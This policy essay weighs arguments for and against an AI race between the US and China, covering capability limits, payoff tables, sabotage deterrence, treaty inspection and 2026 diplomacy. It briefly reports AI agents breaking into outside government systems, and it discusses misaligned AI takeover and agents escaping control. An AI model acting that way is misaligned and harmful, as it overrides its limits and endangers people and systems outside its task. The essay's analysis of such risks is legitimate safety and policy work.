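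Theft is especially damaging to the argument for a careful leader. Suppose a company finishes a powerful model and plans to spend six months testing it before using it for research. If a rival steals the model in the first week, the company loses the lead it planned to use for testing, and the rival may use the model without testing it. By moving quickly, the careful company has helped its rival get a powerful model sooner. It would have been safer to develop the model later, with better security.

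Pacing and security therefore support each other, and a racing country has reason to want both. Protecting models from theft is one of the few safety measures that also preserves a lead. But security doesn't make a model aligned, and a company could use its whole delay to keep Chinese spies out without learning any more about what its own AI will do.

### Limits that every company would share

Because a cautious company risks falling behind its American rivals, OpenAI has also proposed limits for the whole industry. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested them in November (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on how far superintelligence should be allowed to exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people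 became more capable, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman still say that competition is good commercially and helps prevent a concentration of power, and they accept that countries want the most capable AI for their security. But they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, a position that goes well beyond Altman's 2024 op-ed.

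Altman and Brockman want to measure capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, with lower figures being better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. A company can calculate perplexity before teaching the model to do any particular job. Altman and Brockman think the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they don't specify the limit, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

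Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers the underlying measure, pretraining loss, useful for research but sees problems in using it as a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, and companies could easily game it. It also doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, so a limit on loss would push companies to do more reinforcement learning instead.

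A limit on perplexity has a serious weakness as a measure to prevent accidents, because a company could keep its model's perplexity exactly at the limit and continue training the model to complete long tasks by trial and error. The result might be a far more capable agent with the same perplexity. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning in August because its models might have critical hacking abilities, and a limit on perplexity alone would not have required that pause.

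A shared limit would still let every company that signed up spend time on safety without falling behind the others. Evaluators inside the companies could supplement perplexity with tests of hacking and AI research, and could look for attempts to train around the limit. The harder problem is that Chinese companies might not accept the limit. American companies could then stay below it only until their lead over China ran out. After that, under Amodei's condition, they would have to speed up again whether or not they had solved alignment.

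## Whether restraint by one side is futile

Much of the case against slowing down depends on how China would respond. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that the United States did not need a moratorium on AI or heavy regulation "because we'll lose the race to China", according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. The premise is that if one side holds back, the other will build the same AI anyway, so the world would face the same accident risk and the cautious side would also lose the race.

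Anyone certain of this premise can leave accidents out of the decision. Suppose that the United States would be first if it went ahead, that superintelligence is equally likely to go wrong whoever builds it, and that a world without it is worth as much as a safe American victory. If China is sure to build it whenever the United States doesn't, then going ahead is better for anyone who even slightly prefers an American victory to a Chinese one, whether the accident risk is 10% or 90%.

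The accident risk matters only if there is some chance that nobody builds superintelligence. The table shows how likely China must be to build it anyway for holding back to be the worse choice for the United States.

| Accident risk | Limit if e = 0.1 | Limit if e = 0.5 | Limit if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 18% | 10% |
| 30% | 81% | 46% | 30% |

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, China has a 20% chance of building it if the United States doesn't, and Chinese dominance would be as disastrous as losing control. A government that puts its own survival first would build it, because 10% is less than 20%. If China's chance of building it were 5%, the same government would hold back.

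The premise combines four claims: that China wants to race, that it can, that it would not respond to American restraint, and that nobody could check an agreement. Someone who is 70% sure of each claim, assuming the ones before it are true, is only 24% sure of all four. At e = 0.5, that person should favour going ahead if the accident risk is 10% and holding back if it is 30%.

### Whether China wants to race and could

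Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several signs that no race to AGI was under way in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and companies let anyone download many of their best models. They also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence on its investment supported the view that it was racing.

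Those signs are weaker now, because Chinese laboratories have begun to talk openly about self-improving AI, and giving models away may be a way to win, as Leavy argues.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, although these were the most advanced chips it could buy with a licence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Chinese are "probably many years behind" in making their own. A government that expected superintelligence to decide everything within two years would presumably buy every chip it could get. China's behaviour makes more sense if its leaders expect a long contest or fear that Washington will cut off their supply. They have some reason for that fear, since the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules again in the week of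 Bessent's remarks, including for data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power.

A country many years behind in chips can be much closer in AI. Amodei puts the American lead over China in models at only 6–12 months. But Chinese companies stay close partly by copying American models, so China's ability to build superintelligence "anyway" depends on how far American companies have already gone. If China would need five more years on its own, American restraint would give alignment researchers much of that time, even if China built the same AI in the end.

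Bessent instead argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. That is a fear of misuse, and the United States could respond to it by using the AI it already has for defence, as Parrack proposes.

### Whether China would respond to restraint

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't take a position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They think no government is in that situation, because each side's choice affects the other's. A country that treats a race as inevitable may therefore start one. When the United States races, Chinese leaders have more reason to fear domination and less reason to believe that both sides could hold back.

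A supporter of racing can answer that restraint might have the opposite effect, since a rival that sees the leader slow down has a better chance of winning. There is little evidence either way. In Fernández Domingos and Han's laboratory race, people were more likely to play safe if their rival had just done so, but they were strangers playing for £2. The American pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks, too short to show how China would respond to a long one.

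### How the reasons for racing could defeat it

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. They also assume that governments are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. They argue that a government would need to race only if these assumptions held, but that a government racing under them faces war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy.

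War could break out before the project was finished, since a country that expects to be dominated has a reason to attack first. Chinese leaders might strike data centres or chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, and hope that the war stayed small.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to avoid this, none of which helps a country that wants to race:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no reason to hurry.
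- The United States might hide the project, but it would probably need too much electricity, equipment and staff to stay secret.
- China might not attack because it thought it could win. The race would then be too close to leave any time for safety.

Spying makes the problem worse, because the American lead shrinks if China can steal the research, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

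Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage would make losing control of AI both more harmful and more likely, though they don't estimate the chance of it happening. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it if it stopped obeying. The very rapid progress that would make a lead decisive would also leave developers little time to work out how to control each new system.

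If the AI did obey, the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely.

The argument about harm is hard to reject, because a supporter of racing can't consistently claim that superintelligence would overwhelm any army and that losing control of it would be a manageable setback. The argument about likelihood is weaker, because it shows that developers would have little time but not how much they need. If alignment turned out to be easy, a few weeks might be enough.

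A supporter can also avoid the trap by claiming that building advanced AI first would give only a useful lead, not decisive power, but that lowers e and so justifies accepting less accident risk.

### How much trust mutual restraint needs

Even if a race would be disastrous, one country shouldn't necessarily hold back alone, which is why Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

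With those payoffs, a country should hold back once it is more than about 11% sure that its rival is holding back too. Katzke and Futerman therefore conclude that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. But this depends heavily on the low value they give to racing alone. In the next table, that value changes and the others stay the same.

| Value of racing alone | How sure a country must be that its rival is holding back |
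|---|---|
| 2 | more than 11% |
| 8 | more than 33% |
| 9.5 | more than 67% |
| 12 | no level of confidence is enough |

Racing alone is worth only 2 because the racer might start a war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. A government that dismissed those dangers might value racing alone at 12, and would then want to cheat even if inspectors could prove that its rival was keeping the agreement. Inspections are therefore of little use unless both governments believe in the danger. President Trump was calling it a "hoax" in September 2026.

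### Three charges against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that supporters of racing underestimate its dangers, overestimate its benefits and neglect the alternatives. They start from the usual prisoner's dilemma and change its payoffs to reflect the greater dangers and smaller benefits they see. They warn that the order of the payoffs matters more than their size.

| Payoffs for one country | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
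|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

On the dangers, they describe five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of 100 million deaths:

- A misaligned AI takes over.
- People use an aligned AI to seize power.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
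- Repeated disruptions weaken society until it collapses.
- People gradually hand over power to AI systems that each do as they are told.

These dangers rest on different assumptions, so doubting one is little reason to doubt the others. If each had an independent 5% chance of happening, to use an invented figure, the chance of at least one would be about 23%, and solving alignment would reduce it only to about 19%. Seizing power and starting a war are deliberate acts, so most of the dangers listed are not accident risks in the narrow sense.

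Racing can undermine alignment research even if it provides better models to study. A test that finds a model dangerous is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. If racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. AI systems may make up for this by doing much more safety work each month, but competition gives companies a reason to use them to improve capabilities instead.

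If both countries race, counting the dangers lowers the value of racing from 2 to 1, but each country still does better by racing, whatever the other does. If it is doubtful that the winner would dominate, the value of racing alone falls from 4 to 3. A country that is sure its rival will hold back then has no preference between racing and restraint, but any doubt about the rival's restraint makes racing the better choice.

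Their case would be stronger if they also counted accidents against a country that races alone, since its AI can go wrong even without a competitor. If the payoff for racing alone were 2, a country should hold back once it was more than 50% sure that its rival would too. With the current payoffs, their case depends on their third criticism, that a country can change what its rival does through deterrence or cooperation.

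### Stopping a rival by sabotage

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from building superintelligence. They called the idea mutually assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. A state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to wreck the project through secret sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missiles.

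If the threat of attack worked, nobody would finish a superintelligence for a while, and researchers would have more time to work on alignment. Countries would not have to sign a treaty or trust each other's promises, but each would need to know what its rival was building and believe that the rival was willing to attack.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves more study, but they see several ways it could fail:

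- **Progress could continue elsewhere.** Sabotage can stop a large data centre but not the invention of better chips and methods. Eventually a developer might not need a large data centre at all.
- **Only missiles might be left.** AI could help companies find and fix weaknesses until cyberattacks and covert sabotage no longer worked.
- **A country could misjudge its rival.** It might believe that a rival was training a dangerous model in a hidden data centre, bomb the site and start a nuclear war. Or a rival's leaders might never have understood that their project would provoke an attack.
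- **The AI could become more dangerous.** Countries would want AI that was good at gaining power over their enemies, and a system trained for that might be harder to keep under control.

Saboteurs could even cause an accident, for example by damaging the systems that monitor a dangerous model.

The risk of war alone does not rule out deterrence, because a race could also lead to war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether deterrence or a race is more dangerous. They think deterrence would be most worth considering if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's domination was imminent. Katzke and Futerman rely on a milder form of deterrence, since they think the fear of war may be enough to keep countries from breaking an agreement.

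### What a treaty would have to check

A treaty could stop the same projects by consent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of AI training runs and ban research leading towards superintelligence, while letting people keep using today's AI. The coalition would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. Lifland mentions this proposal as one possible model for a deal with China.

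Such a treaty would lower the accident risk by keeping everyone from building the most dangerous systems until developers could do so safely. It could fail if a country hid chips or if better methods made it possible to build these systems with few chips. Research would be even harder to police than chips, because a new idea may need only a few people and modest experiments.

Countries also have reason to dislike inspections. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to detect cheating but not enough to threaten a country's security. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that this balance is easier to achieve when a technology's military uses are easy to tell apart from its civilian ones and it isn't already spread throughout the economy and the armed forces.

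AI in general has neither feature, so Katzke and Futerman don't expect a treaty covering all AI to succeed. They think superintelligence is different, because nobody depends on it yet and building it would require enormous data centres that satellites can see. Countries could keep those data centres separate from the ones their armed forces use, so that inspections would reveal few military secrets. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips would provide further checks.

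The argument that a treaty could be checked was more convincing in December 2024, when a huge training run was the clearest sign of an attempt to build more advanced AI. By late 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of the research themselves. A data centre running AI researchers looks the same from a satellite as one running customer-service agents. Inspectors would therefore need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were, which again raises the problem of protecting secrets. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that more efficient methods, or training spread over many sites, would make a treaty harder to check.

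Katzke and Futerman think a treaty would need little enforcement, because no rational country would want to race if it trusted the other to hold back. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think enforcement would have to be very strong, perhaps even for small violations. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but admit that there are few concrete proposals.

Sanctions work slowly, and Aschenbrenner expects a cheater could gain a decisive advantage within months. If he is right, inspectors would have to catch cheating early, while the evidence is still ambiguous. His objection is weaker if the cheater also fears losing control of what it builds.

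Some forms of cooperation need much less checking. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that countries work together on alignment techniques, misuse prevention and preparation for AI's social effects. If China used an American method to keep its AI agents from escaping, Americans would be safer even if China broke every other promise. The gain would be smaller if the method also helped China build more capable agents.

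### Pausing before there is a deal

Lifland's plan to pause, negotiate and fall back on slow development doesn't require trust at the beginning. The United States would stop AI research first, partly to gain time and partly to convince China that it was serious. A pause is more believable than a speech because it requires a sacrifice that a country interested only in winning would be reluctant to make.

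The pause directly lowers the accident risk while it lasts, but American negotiators would need to find out whether China was also holding back or was using the talks to catch up. They would also need to decide in advance when to abandon the talks. If the talks failed after a four-month pause in which China had worked at full speed, a nine-month American lead would have shrunk to five months, leaving less time for slow, careful development. The plan could fail if China dragged out the talks or if American leaders lost patience just before a deal.

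Chinese leaders might also misread a longer American pause as a sign of technical trouble or public anger, because companies paused training in 2026 after their own models had attacked outside systems. There was some public anger. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, which KSL reported, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

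### What Washington and Beijing have done

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington in late September 2026. According to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both in a one-page statement with few details. The two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

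Some people compared the U.S.-China channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Even so, if American agents accidentally broke into Chinese power stations, as OpenAI's agents broke into Australian government systems, a quick explanation through the channel might keep Beijing from treating it as an act of war. That would limit the harm from an accident without making one less likely.

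Trump ruled out closer cooperation within days. On 26 September he said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (quoted in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). Three days later he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones.

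His concern is a blunt version of the one Coe and Vaynman describe. It is reasonable when applied to joint research that would reveal how American models work, but much less so when applied to safety tests, which can show that a model is dangerous without revealing how to build it.

His own government seems to accept that distinction. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could reduce the accident risk slightly if companies on both sides used them and delayed models that failed. They would reduce it less if each government told its companies that delaying a model meant losing.

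At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen later that month, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's call is some evidence against the claim that China would race no matter what. But a country that is behind benefits from asking the leading country to be careful, so a Chinese offer to accept inspections would be much stronger evidence.

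The two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that competition had "nothing to do with" a promise not to launch major military operations without a human being involved. He is partly right, since a country can keep that promise and still build superintelligence as fast as it likes. But in a war, the side that waits for human approval may be slower, so the promise would come under the same pressure as other safety measures. The promise would also be very hard to check, because an outside observer can't easily tell whether an officer considered an attack or simply approved what an AI recommended.
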